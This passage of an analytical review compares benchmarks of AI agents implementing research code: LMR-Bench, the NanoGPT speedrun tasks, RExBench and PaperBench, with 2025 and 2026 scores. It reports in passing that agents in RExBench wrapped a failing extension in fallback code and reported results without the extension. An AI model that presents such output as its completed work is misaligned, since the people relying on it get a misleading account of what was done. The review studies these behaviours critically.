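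Pass rates by category could have allowed a rough comparison of standard and new functions under the same kind of test, which SciReplicate-Bench lacks. Five tasks would be too few for a firm answer, but a list of which ones each model passed would still help.

The papers' age is another problem. The DPO code had been public for nearly two years when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in April 2025, so both models had probably seen it in training. The method has since become standard. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) lists DPO under "Preference Tuning Basics" and includes SimPO in an "Algorithm Zoo" from 2023 and 2024. If a current model writes the DPO loss correctly, that shows it knows a common technique, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can implement unfamiliar ideas.

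Contamination might also explain why the repository helped so little, because a model that remembered a function wouldn't need the surrounding files. Contamination evidently didn't guarantee success, since o4-mini got the DPO formula wrong. Comparing older papers with those published after the models were trained would show how much memory helped, but Yan and colleagues don't break the results down by year.

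### Newer models

Researchers still cite LMR-Bench, for example in *RECLAIM* (September 2026), a paper on whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. But nobody appears to have published LMR-Bench scores for 2026 models, which are far stronger than the three in the table.

Such results can become outdated quickly, as CORE-Bench shows. That benchmark has agents run a paper's complete code and report the results, so it tests routine work more than new methods. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold built on Claude Code than with the benchmark's own, especially after a manual review corrected some grading errors. The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. LMR-Bench's scores also depend on particular scaffolds and disputed grading, so anyone rerunning it would need to examine both before attributing any improvement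 to the models.

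## The NanoGPT speedrun: adding a described improvement to working training code

Unlike the masked-function tests, the speedrun benchmark by Zhao and colleagues starts from a complete training script, and the agent only has to add an improvement that somebody else has already found. Agents should do well at this if routine code is the main thing holding them back, but with the models of early 2025, even the best combination of model, description and search method recovered only 46 percent of the known improvement. Some of what they failed to add was closer to engineering than to new methods, though, which makes the result harder to interpret.

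### The contest and its 19 tasks

Contestants in the speedrun train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They all use eight Nvidia H100 processors and are timed until the model's loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. Between mid-2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three.

For each pair of consecutive records, the agent's task is to cut the older time to the newer one. Zhao and colleagues used the 21 records set by May 2025 but left out number 7, whose whole gain came from upgrading PyTorch, the software library the script uses, which left 19 tasks. The agent may not change the data files or the amount of validation text, so it can't improve its time by making the test easier.

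In the first task, the target is a script that takes 31.4 minutes instead of 45. One of the changes concerns word order. The older script adds a learned position vector to each token. The newer one uses rotary embeddings, a technique from earlier research, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle θ that depends on the token's position. If q₁ and q₂ are the two halves of such a vector, the rotated vector is

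$$q' = (q_1\cos\theta + q_2\sin\theta,\;\; -q_1\sin\theta + q_2\cos\theta)$$

The newer script also changes the learning-rate schedule, limits gradients in a new way and doubles the batch size, so even this single step in the contest mixes an architectural change with ordinary tuning.

### Three ways to describe a change

Zhao and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, draft three hints for each task, then checked and corrected them by hand. The first is pseudocode for the algorithm. The second is a plain-text explanation of what changed and why. The third is a mini-paper with an abstract, a method section and results, written so that a competent engineer could implement the change. They also instructed R1 to include the pseudocode in the mini-paper.

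The hints aren't perfect. The pseudocode for the first task gives only the first half of the rotation formula above, so the model has to supply the other half, a small demand because rotary embeddings are well known. The text hint describes an increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is a factor of 1.2. It also lists periodic saving of the model, which does nothing for speed.

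In another respect, the hints are more detailed than a real paper. R1 wrote them with access to the human changes, and they include details that researchers often leave out, such as the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A low score here is therefore less likely to result from an incomplete description than a low score on SciReplicate-Bench.

### The fraction of speedup recovered

The score for a task is the *fraction of speedup recovered*, the part of the known improvement that the agent's script reproduces:

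$$\mathrm{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

Here t_i is the training time of the older record, t_{i+1} is that of the newer one, and t′_{i+1} is the time the agent's script takes to reach the same loss. Suppose the older record took 600 seconds and the newer one 500. An agent whose script takes 560 seconds has saved 40 of the 100 seconds and scores 0.40. An unchanged script scores zero, a slower one scores below zero, and one that beats the newer record scores above 1.

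Zhao and colleagues average this over the 19 tasks, which gives every record the same weight. The speedup to reproduce is 13.6 minutes in the first task but only about 3.5 seconds in the last, where a run that happens to finish one second late loses 0.28 of a point.

### How much the agents recovered

The experiment covered four models, five search methods and six sets of hints (none, each of the three hints alone, pseudocode with text, and all three). Running each combination three times on each of 19 tasks made 6,840 runs. Each run could last up to 20 hours, and any one script up to an hour.

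The search methods differ in how they use earlier attempts. Flat search writes many separate versions of the script and keeps the best. The other four build on their best attempt so far, and two of these, AIDE and multi-AIDE, also use some of their steps to repair scripts that crashed.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. The table gives the scores with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

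| Model | Pseudocode | Text | Mini-paper | Pseudocode and text | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

As the first row shows, o3-mini scored 0.41 with the pseudocode but only 0.16 with the mini-paper alone, even though the mini-paper was supposed to contain the pseudocode. Zhao and colleagues suspect that o3-mini handles long prompts badly. If so, part of its difficulty was finding the algorithm in a longer text, before it wrote any code. The other three models don't show this pattern. R1 needed several hints together to do well, and it generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because its attempts at the complicated changes were full of bugs.

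The scaffold made a large difference when o3-mini had all three hints. It scored 0.24 with flat search and 0.46 with multi-AIDE, the best result in the study. The model and the descriptions were the same, so the gain came from building on earlier attempts. But with a single hint, flat search did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. It was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a typical run by either model recovered almost nothing, and a minority of good runs produced their averages in the table.

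Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro seem to have failed in different ways. Claude wrote far more scripts that crashed than any other model. Gemini wrote the fewest, but its working scripts were seldom much faster, and Zhao and colleagues think it wrote reliable code without properly implementing the improvements in the hints. Crashes suggest a problem with routine programming, although a complicated new method also makes them more likely. A script that runs but lacks the improvement is better evidence that the model had trouble with the method itself.

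Agents found later records harder. The sophistication of the ideas may not be the reason, because later records also start from a more heavily optimised script and leave less time to save, and some bundle many edits. Record 20 combines merged weight matrices, a mix of long and short attention windows, a new attention scale, a lower constant in the Adam optimiser and a batched version of another optimiser. An agent that gets four of these right and one wrong may end up with a script that doesn't train.

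### A new library, and building on one's own code

Record 12 was one of the hardest for the agents. It cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03 by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for writing custom forms of attention. PyTorch's developers released it in August 2024, which may have been too late for R1 and o3-mini to learn about it in training. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a blog post about FlexAttention, with usage examples, to the agents' instructions.

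The blog post didn't help. R1's score fell from 0.09 to 0.07, and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.06. A score of 0.10 means saving about 13 of the 130 seconds that the human record saved. Not knowing the library can't have been the only obstacle, unless a blog post is too little to learn it from.

The result is odd because the idea behind record 12 is simple. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, rated the originality of 77 speedrun records with the help of Claude Code. It describes record 12 as essentially a move to a new library and uses it as an example of a fairly shallow contribution with a large effect. The record also lengthened the text that the model processes at once from about 1,000 tokens to about 64,000, which probably meant reworking how the script feeds in its data. So the agents may have struggled with the engineering work of fitting an existing tool into an existing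 program.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues had an agent, o3-mini with multi-AIDE and all hints, start from the original script and add each later improvement to its own previous result instead of the human record. It recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second, and none of the third.

The agent recovered about 60 percent when it started the second task from the human script, but only 20 percent when it started from its own. The description of the improvement was the same both times, so the drop must come from the starting code or from chance. Faults in the agent's first step could have interfered. The hints describe edits to the human script, so they may also no longer have fit the agent's version. The experiment suggests that scores on a single improvement overstate how well an agent would do on a whole replication, where every part builds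 on code it wrote earlier. It covers one model and three repetitions, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

### What the score measures

The improvement the agent must add in each task is new to the script, but often not otherwise new. Zhao and colleagues sort the records by type. Of the 19 tasks, two involve tuning hyperparameters (one halves a single constant, the other reduces the batch size), two change the numerical precision of some calculations, and one spreads the optimiser's work across processors. The other 14 concern embeddings, attention, architecture and the optimiser.

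Many of those 14 came from existing papers. By METR's classification, only one of the first 20 records introduced an idea that originated in the speedrun: Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have since adopted it. The other early records imported or adapted known techniques. A language model that adds rotary embeddings to a training script is therefore repeating what many programmers have done, and we can't learn much from the benchmark about implementing ideas that nobody has coded yet.

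Method and engineering are hard to separate in later records too. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a blog post about the contest, divides a later batch of improvements into machine learning and engineering and roughly estimates the seconds each one saved. The machine learning items add up to 19 seconds and the engineering items to 9. But the machine learning list includes wider use of bfloat16, a lower-precision number format, and someone else might well count that change as engineering.

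Because the score is based on time, an agent can also implement a method correctly and still lose most of the credit. Suppose the older script needs 1,000 steps of 0.6 seconds, or 600 seconds, and the record uses a new optimiser that needs 800 steps of 0.625 seconds, or 500 seconds. An agent writes the same optimiser less efficiently. Its script also needs 800 steps, but each takes 0.7 seconds, so it finishes in 560 seconds and scores 0.40. At 0.75 seconds per step it would score zero, even though its optimiser is mathematically identical to the record's and would pass the same unit test on its output.

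An agent could also speed up training with a trick unrelated to the hint. To see how often this happened, Zhao and colleagues measured how similar the agents' scripts were to the human ones, and had R1 estimate what share of the human changes each script contained. Both measures rose with the speedup, so agents that achieved larger speedups had generally done more of what the hint described. For most hints and models, similarity was only modestly correlated with speedup, so some scripts may have been correct but slow, and others may have been fast for other reasons.

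A lower score on the speedrun than on SciReplicate-Bench or LMR-Bench would mean very little, because the speedrun requires code that is fast as well as correct and gives partial credit, whereas a masked function in the other two benchmarks either passes its tests or fails.

### Speedrun results from 2026

No scores for 2026 models on the 19 original tasks seem to be public. Researchers have mostly run newer agents on the contest itself, where the goal is to find improvements rather than reproduce a described one.

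By April 2026 the official history credited four records partly to AI agents. METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, but says they look much like other recent records by humans. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the size of the attention window, a bug in the standard code that human contestants had missed for months.

The AI company Prime Intellect has run the largest public experiments, on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds, so slow code is not penalised. Agents may change only the optimiser, the training schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs by two agents over two weeks in May. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. Bakouch (2026)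 says in *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about the project, that the team restarted the agents shortly before publication with the latest human records and told them to improve on those. The result therefore combines adding known improvements with finding new ones.

A later comparison, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, covers 153 runs by 18 models. The agents begin with a script that needs 3,290 steps, and the best claimed record is 2,600, as Prime Intellect explains. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closes 81.7 percent of the gap:

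$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} \approx 0.817$$

This figure is the same kind of fraction as Zhao and colleagues' score, but the difference between it and o3-mini's 0.46 should not be read as progress. Fable 5 was not given a set of 19 described changes to add, it worked only on the training algorithm, and the figure is its best result, from a run of nearly nine days. After 24 hours it had closed about 41 percent of the gap. The result does show that a 2026 model can substantially improve a training method on its own, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to write method code.

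Other 2026 results are less favorable. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, coding agents recovered only 9.3 percent of the human progress. They spent most of their computing time tuning hyperparameters and rarely tried a new algorithm. Claude Code and another agent, Autoresearch, considered algorithmic changes more often but still tended to avoid implementing them. The agents may have favored tuning because it is a safer way to save a few seconds and the contest rewards both approaches in the same way, so these results don't necessarily mean they are bad at implementing new methods.

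METR (2026) estimated in July that human contestants need very roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1 percent improvement. Based on preliminary agent runs costing more than $10,000, it estimated that humans become better value than agents once the budget exceeds a threshold somewhere between zero and $3,000.

The nearest current test of adding a described improvement is *D2K-Bench* (2026), in which agents turn experts' designs into GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor. Unlike a speedrun score, its results separate correctness from speed. Three models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol) wrote correct kernels for every workload in all 26 tasks, but speed still varied. The experts' own kernels ran 2.33 times as fast as the first correct versions by Fable 5, and guidance raised the share of kernels that were both correct and faster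 than a set threshold. On these tasks, then, correctness was no longer the obstacle for the strongest models, and the description helped with performance.

### RExBench: extending a paper's own code

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether agents can add something to a working program, but it checks the result and not the speed. Each of the 12 tasks starts from a published paper and its repository. An expert describes an extension, a further experiment that builds on the paper, and the agent has to write the code for it.

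One task extends WinoDict, a study of whether language models can learn an invented word from a definition in the prompt. The extension replaces the invented words with real English words given new meanings, to test whether the old meaning interferes. The agent must pick replacement words from lists sorted by frequency, put each into the right grammatical form, build three new datasets and run the model on them. The research question is new, but nearly all of the code is data processing.

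An expert first wrote a solution for each task and recorded its results. An agent succeeds if its code produces the same numbers. When results vary from run to run, the agent's results must fall within two standard deviations of the average of five runs of the expert's code. Edwards and colleagues keep the solutions private, which protects the benchmark from contamination much better than a public contest could.

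They tested six models, each in two scaffolds: OpenHands, which Yan and colleagues also used for LMR-Bench, and aider, which edits the code in roughly one pass. Every agent tried every task five times. The best, Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands, succeeded in 33 percent of its attempts and produced code that ran without errors in 68 percent. About half of its programs that ran therefore gave the wrong numbers, similar to the pattern in SciReplicate-Bench.

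None of the agents could run Python while they worked, so they couldn't test their code and fix errors as a programmer normally would. Wrong file paths and invalid values caused a large share of the crashes, and the scores therefore probably understate what the same models could do in an ordinary working environment.

Edwards and colleagues also tried two levels of hints. The first gives details such as which file to edit or where to find a setting. The second adds step-by-step instructions for the whole solution. The table shows the share of successful runs in OpenHands, including a later test of Claude 4.5 Opus.

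| Model | No hints | Location hints | Step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 37% | 43% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33% | 43% | 43% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42% | 62% | 50% |

All four models improved when they were given hints about where things were. Only GPT-5 improved further with step-by-step hints, which explain how to carry out the extension itself. With 60 runs per figure, differences of a few points could be chance. Still, if working out the method were the main difficulty, the step-by-step hints should have helped more than the location hints.

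This is clearer in individual tasks. In one extension, the agent has to evaluate an existing model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, on a test of whether language models can keep track of objects. Without hints, code from both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus crashed in all five runs. With location hints, both models succeeded every time. With step-by-step hints, Opus's code ran but never succeeded. In another task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always succeeded until it was given detailed hints, which included an instruction to use a particular helper function. It couldn't use the function correctly, although it had written equivalent code itself without the instruction.

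### Does the kind of change matter?

RExBench comes closer than the speedrun to comparing new and standard code, because Edwards and colleagues label each extension by what it changes and grade them all the same way. Three tasks change the algorithm, four the model, and four the data or evaluation, while one falls between model and data. Without hints, Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands succeeded in 33 percent of runs on the algorithm tasks, 35 percent on the model tasks and 40 percent on the data and evaluation tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 60, 40 and 40 percent, respectively. It did best on the algorithm tasks, which should be the hardest if models are weak at implementing new methods.

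These numbers aren't enough to answer the question, because a difference of one task would change the order. The labels also don't match the distinction between new-method and standard code very well. For example, one "algorithm" task uses a standard formula to measure the complexity of programming problems.

Every agent failed two of the tasks at every hint level. One was to train a smaller model to categorise annotations, and the other was to repeat an existing study with a different, openly available language model. Swapping one model for another requires no new idea, but the agents typically edited only about 40 percent of the files that the expert had changed. The strongest agents nearly always succeeded at a task that takes more thought but less editing, which was to change how a study of the board game Othello represents the board, from black and white to current player and opponent.

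A statistical analysis by Edwards and colleagues supports this reading. Agents did worse on extensions when the expert's solution changed more lines of code. The number of files in the repository had no significant effect, nor did the number of citations to the paper, which they used as a rough measure of how familiar the topic was. With only 12 tasks, the analysis could easily have missed an effect of familiarity.

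Edwards and colleagues examined silent errors, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer, in their two best agents. Mistakes in logic outnumbered wrong values by about two to one, but 16 of 24 errors needed only a small local fix. Some involved catching an error and running fallback code, a programming habit that is sensible elsewhere. In one task, both agents misused a library for handling sentence structure, and the library raised an error. Their code caught the error and fell back on the original paper's version, so the program ran to the end and reported results without the extension.

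## PaperBench: what an overall replication score contains

In PaperBench the agent starts from a paper and an empty folder, whereas in the speedrun and RExBench it starts from a working program. It therefore has to write the standard code as well as the new method, and a single score covers both. A score near 100 percent is still evidence about the new method, because an agent that failed much of any heavily weighted part would score lower. The best published scores on the code-only version of PaperBench are now above 90 percent.

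### Rebuilding a paper from nothing

Starace and colleagues chose 20 spotlight and oral papers from the 2024 ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. They left out papers that need several machines, a closed model such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also required each paper to have enough detail in its text to replicate the results from scratch, so these papers are probably easier to replicate than most.

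The agent never sees the rubric and has to work out from the paper which experiments matter. Its folder must include a script that runs everything. When the attempt ends, the examiners copy the folder to a clean machine and run the script there, which lets them tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. The model judge then grades the code, the log of the run and any output files.

### From thousands of requirements to one number

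Leaf requirements score 1 or 0, and the scores rise through the rubric as weighted averages:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here s_i is the score of one lower requirement and w_i is its weight. The same calculation repeats up the tree to give one score for the paper. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the 20 papers' scores.

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaf requirements: 3,674 for code development (the code appears correct), 4,076 for execution (it ran) and 566 for result match.

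Execution has the most requirements, but these counts are a poor guide to the score. One paper, on neural networks trained to satisfy physical equations, supplies 1,815 of the execution requirements. Without it, code development would outnumber execution by 3,548 to 2,261. Yet that paper contributes a twentieth of the headline figure, the same as a paper with 69 leaf requirements.

Leaf counts can mislead within a paper too, because the weights reflect how important a requirement is, not how many leaves it has or how hard it is to implement. Suppose a rubric has a data branch with weight 1, split into 30 equal leaves, and a method branch with weight 3, split into six equal leaves. Each data leaf is then worth about 0.8 percent of the total score, and each method leaf is worth 12.5 percent.

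### Where the 2025 agents got their points

Starace and colleagues used two scaffolds. BasicAgent lets the model stop at any point, and most models stopped far too early. IterativeAgent removes that option and prompts the model to take one step at a time. The change raised the score of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 13.2 to 24.4 percent, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0 to 16.1 percent.

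PaperBench also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning. The human figures in the table come from the best of three attempts at each of three papers, after 48 hours of work. The participants could use AI assistants.

| Attempt | Code development | Execution | Result match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
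| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The last row covers only the three papers the humans worked on, so it isn't directly comparable with the other rows, which cover all 20. On those three papers, o1 scored 26.6 percent overall.

A rough estimate from the table is that code development carries between 51 and 56 percent of the total weight. In its shorter run, o1 scored 43.3 percent on code development, 4.5 percent on execution and zero on matching results, for an overall score of 24.4. Only a code development weight in that range fits these scores, and it means code development supplied at least 22 of the 24.4 points. The estimate treats the 20 rubrics as one, which isn't exactly right, but Claude's scores give a similar answer of 57 to 59 percent.

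In 2025, the overall score mostly measured how much plausible code an agent had written. The agents' submitted scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes, although the limit was 12 hours. In the longer run, o1's score barely rose after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues conclude that the models could write a lot of code but were bad at integrating, testing and running it.

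Those are largely routine engineering skills, so the result gives some support to the idea that engineering holds agents back. But the human scores fall in the same order, from 72 to 20 to 9 percent. Part of the drop must come from the difficulty of the task, since a result can match only if the code is right, the experiment finishes and the numbers agree with the paper's.

### Why the types don't separate new from standard code

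The split between code development and execution requirements doesn't match the split between a paper's new method and routine work. One of the 20 papers is about predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after someone updates it to fix an error. One of its code development requirements is for code that runs an existing model on a public collection of language tasks and grades the answers by exact match, which is ordinary data preparation and evaluation. The FRE rubric's requirement to sort rewards into 32 bins is also labeled code development, but it is part of a new network.

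The other two types, execution and result match, are just as mixed. In the paper on forgetting, an execution requirement calls for a full evaluation of the new forecasting method with one of its terms removed. A result match requirement then covers whether removing the term makes the forecasts worse. Both requirements concern the paper's own idea, although neither is graded on the source code alone.

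Some leaves combine new and standard code. One in the FRE rubric requires a new encoder–decoder network and an IQL policy that depends on its output. IQL comes from earlier work, so anyone relabelling the rubric by novelty would have to split this leaf or label it arbitrarily.

Starace and colleagues report PaperBench results by requirement type and by paper, but don't separate a paper's new method from its standard code. The 2026 papers with new PaperBench scores don't either, so none of these papers shows how well agents do on the new parts alone.

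### One total, many explanations

An invented rubric shows how much an overall score can hide. Suppose a paper's requirements fall into four branches, and an agent passes the following share of each.

| Invented branch | Weight | Share passed | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 80% | 10.00 |
| New method | 3 | 30% | 11.25 |
| Baselines | 2 | 60% | 15.00 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 50% | 12.50 |
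| Total | 8 | | 48.75 |

The agent scores 48.75 percent. The new method has the largest weight of any branch but contributes under a quarter of the points (11.25 of 48.75). The agent passes 60 percent of the weight on the three standard branches combined, twice its rate on the new method. Both claims about AI models would be true of this agent, because it is weaker on new-method code and its overall score mostly reflects routine engineering.

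Someone who saw only the total couldn't know that. Let m be the percentage passed on the new method and r the percentage passed on the standard branches taken together. The total is 48.75 whenever

$$\frac{3m + 5r}{8} = 48.75, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = 78 - 0.6m$$

An agent could reach the same total by getting nothing right in the new method and passing 78 percent of the standard code, or by implementing the new method perfectly and passing only 18 percent of that code. The total is therefore consistent with any score on the new method from 0 to 100 percent.

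This freedom shrinks as the total rises. Under these weights, the standard code contributes at most 62.5 points, so a total of 90 requires at least 27.5 of the new method's 37.5 points, or 73 percent. At a total of 93, the minimum is 81 percent. These minimums depend heavily on the new method's weight. If it were only a tenth of the total, an agent could score 93 while passing just 30 percent of the new method.

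It therefore matters how much weight real rubrics give to new methods. Starace and colleagues print part of the FRE rubric, in which the branch for implementing "the necessary methods", including the new encoder, has a weight of 3. A branch's share of the score also depends on the weights of the branches beside it, and "methods" could include the older algorithms that Frans and colleagues used for comparison, so the 3 alone doesn't give a percentage for new code. But it is evidence against the assumption that novelty contributes little to the score.

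The way PaperBench built its rubrics supports the same conclusion. A typical rubric starts from the requirement that the paper's core contributions have been reproduced, then gives each contribution its own branch. The authors who helped write the rubrics also had good reason to consider their own ideas important. Standard code can still earn a lot of credit within those branches, because testing a contribution requires datasets, baselines and metrics.

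### Grading the code without running it

Starace and colleagues estimate that a full PaperBench run with o1 costs about $400 per paper, plus $66 for grading. Because of this expense, they released a simpler version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which drops the execution and result requirements and grades only code development. It needs no GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper.

On this version, o1 scored 43.4 percent, almost the same as its score on the code requirements of the full test. Having to run experiments apparently didn't make it worse at writing code, perhaps because it made little effort to run them.

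The two versions agree less well in detail. For o1, the correlation between code-only and full scores was 0.48, so the code-only score accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in the full score. This is surprisingly weak, given that code supplied nearly all of o1's points in the full test. The weight given to code differs between papers, which would weaken the correlation. Chance probably contributes too, since o1 scored 21, 0 and 29 percent in three full attempts at the paper on physical equations.

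The judge is also least reliable on code. Starace and colleagues compared its decisions with human grades of replication attempts for five papers. They report F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of true passes that it found, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. With o3-mini as the judge, F1 was 0.94 for matching results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code development. Random guessing scored 0.45 on the code requirements, so the judge's score was about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

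The judge's lower accuracy on code makes sense because it has to decide whether a program is correct without running it, and in a large submission it may see only the ten files it ranked as most relevant. When it checks a result, it compares numbers in an output file with a claim in the paper.

A comparison of new and standard code would depend mainly on these less reliable decisions. Random mistakes by the judge would make any real difference harder to see. A higher error rate on one kind of code could create a false difference, for instance if the judge graded correct data loaders accurately but often misgraded unfamiliar loss functions. The published F1 scores don't show whether this happens.

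A score of 100 percent isn't realistic for a human expert either. Starace and colleagues note that even the original authors' repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, so they wouldn't be expected to get a perfect score.

### Giving agents code for related techniques

If agents have trouble with parts of a method that other researchers have already coded, showing them that code should help. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests this with xKG (executable knowledge graphs), a system that stores papers, techniques and pieces of working code in a database, along with the links between them.

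To build the graph, a language model first lists the main techniques in the target paper. The system then collects ten related papers, some from the target paper's references and some from a web search, and keeps those with a public repository. It leaves out every repository that PaperBench forbids. For each technique, it finds the matching code, rewrites it as a small self-contained module with a test, and debugs the module until it runs. It deletes any technique it can't find code for.

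An agent can consult the graph for an overview of the techniques while planning and again for code while writing. Another model checks that the code is relevant before the agent sees it.

The experiment used five papers from the code-only version and took the best of three attempts at each. The table shows scores without and with xKG. PaperCoder is a scaffold for writing a whole repository from a paper.

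| Scaffold and model | FRE without | FRE with | Five-paper average without | Five-paper average with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, o3-mini | 14.8 | 14.7 | 17.9 | 24.6 |
| IterativeAgent, o3-mini | 19.4 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 31.9 |
| IterativeAgent, DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3 | 31.9 | 27.0 | 35.2 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 39.8 | 50.4 | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-R1 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 52.2 | 60.3 |

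The average rose 6.7 to 10.9 points in these five combinations, but the effect varied a lot between papers. The largest gains were on a study of how DPO, the preference-training method from LMR-Bench, changes a language model to make it less toxic. With DeepSeek-R1 in IterativeAgent, the score on this paper went from 16.2 to 47.4. The paper's contribution is an analysis of DPO, which other people had invented and coded. You would expect a large gain on such a paper if xKG mainly helps with borrowed components.

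On a paper about a new way to infer a simulator's settings from its output, three of the five combinations scored slightly lower with xKG, while PaperCoder with DeepSeek-R1 gained 21.9 points. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there were only three attempts per paper and only the best one counted.

In further tests, removing the code from the graph lowered the average for PaperCoder with o3-mini from 53.2 to 48.7. That drop is about 42 percent of the total gain, so written descriptions of the techniques and of the paper's structure must have helped as well. Code could also do harm when the system supplied neatly rewritten modules without checking their relevance, because agents followed code that looked similar to what they needed but did something else.

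These results suggest that some of the points agents lose on PaperBench are for techniques that already exist in public code. They don't show how many, because the gains aren't broken down by requirement. The code might have improved a component of the new method, a baseline or the evaluation. The choice of scaffold mattered more than xKG did. Moving o3-mini from BasicAgent to PaperCoder raised its average by 24 points with no extra code.

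### Full scores in 2026

Recent scores on the full test are only modestly higher than those from 2025. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents, giving each 24 hours per paper. Its own system, AiScientist, divides the work among specialised agents that keep their plans, notes and experiment logs in shared files. In November, *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) added a system that turns the paper into an explicit list of requirements before writing any code. Both papers used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

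| System | Model | Full PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent | GLM-5 | 22.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 29.5% |
| CLEAR | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% |
| AiScientist | Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% |
| AiScientist | GLM-5 | 33.7% |

Stronger models have come out since, but none seems to have a public score on the full benchmark. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex uses a ten-paper subset, so its results aren't directly comparable with full-benchmark scores.

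GLM-5 scored 11 points higher in AiScientist than in BasicAgent. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files from AiScientist, its score fell by 6.4 points. Liu and colleagues found that CLEAR's score fell from 29.9 to 24.1 without its list of requirements. These additions helped the underlying model keep track of a long project, but did not make it better at inventing or understanding algorithms.

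This is the best support in the PaperBench results for the claim that overall scores reflect engineering, if engineering includes planning, record-keeping and checking. But the gains can't all be attributed to standard code, because good notes also help an agent implement a new method correctly, for example by preserving a detail from an appendix that it would otherwise forget before writing the code.

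The table also isn't a reliable measure of how far agents have come since 2025. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than o1, but it scored lower on eight of the 20 papers. On FRE it got 14.1 percent, compared with o1's average of 31.3. GPT-5.4 may grade more strictly than o3-mini, which graded the 2025 attempts. GPT-5.5 may also have done less work than the task required, since Chen and colleagues found that Codex took far fewer steps than the other systems. Either way, a difference of a few points between years is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

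### Code-only scores in 2026

The code-only scores look completely different. Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, published these in August 2026 with the release of Qwen3.8:

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |

All five models used BasicAgent, with up to 12 hours per run, and the scores are averages of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. The results table lists the test as "PaperBench", and only a note below it identifies this as the code-only version. A reader who missed the note could easily conclude that agents had gone from replicating a third of a paper to nearly all of it.

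Dropping the execution and result requirements explains only part of the gap between 30 and 90 percent. If code development carries a little over half the weight in the full test, GPT-5.5 passed at most about 60 percent of the code-development requirements, even if its whole score came from them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90.5 percent in the code-only test. The remaining difference must come from the newer model, the different scaffold and judge, or the freedom to spend the whole run writing code. Nobody seems to have run the same agent on both versions with the same judge, which would show how much each factor matters.

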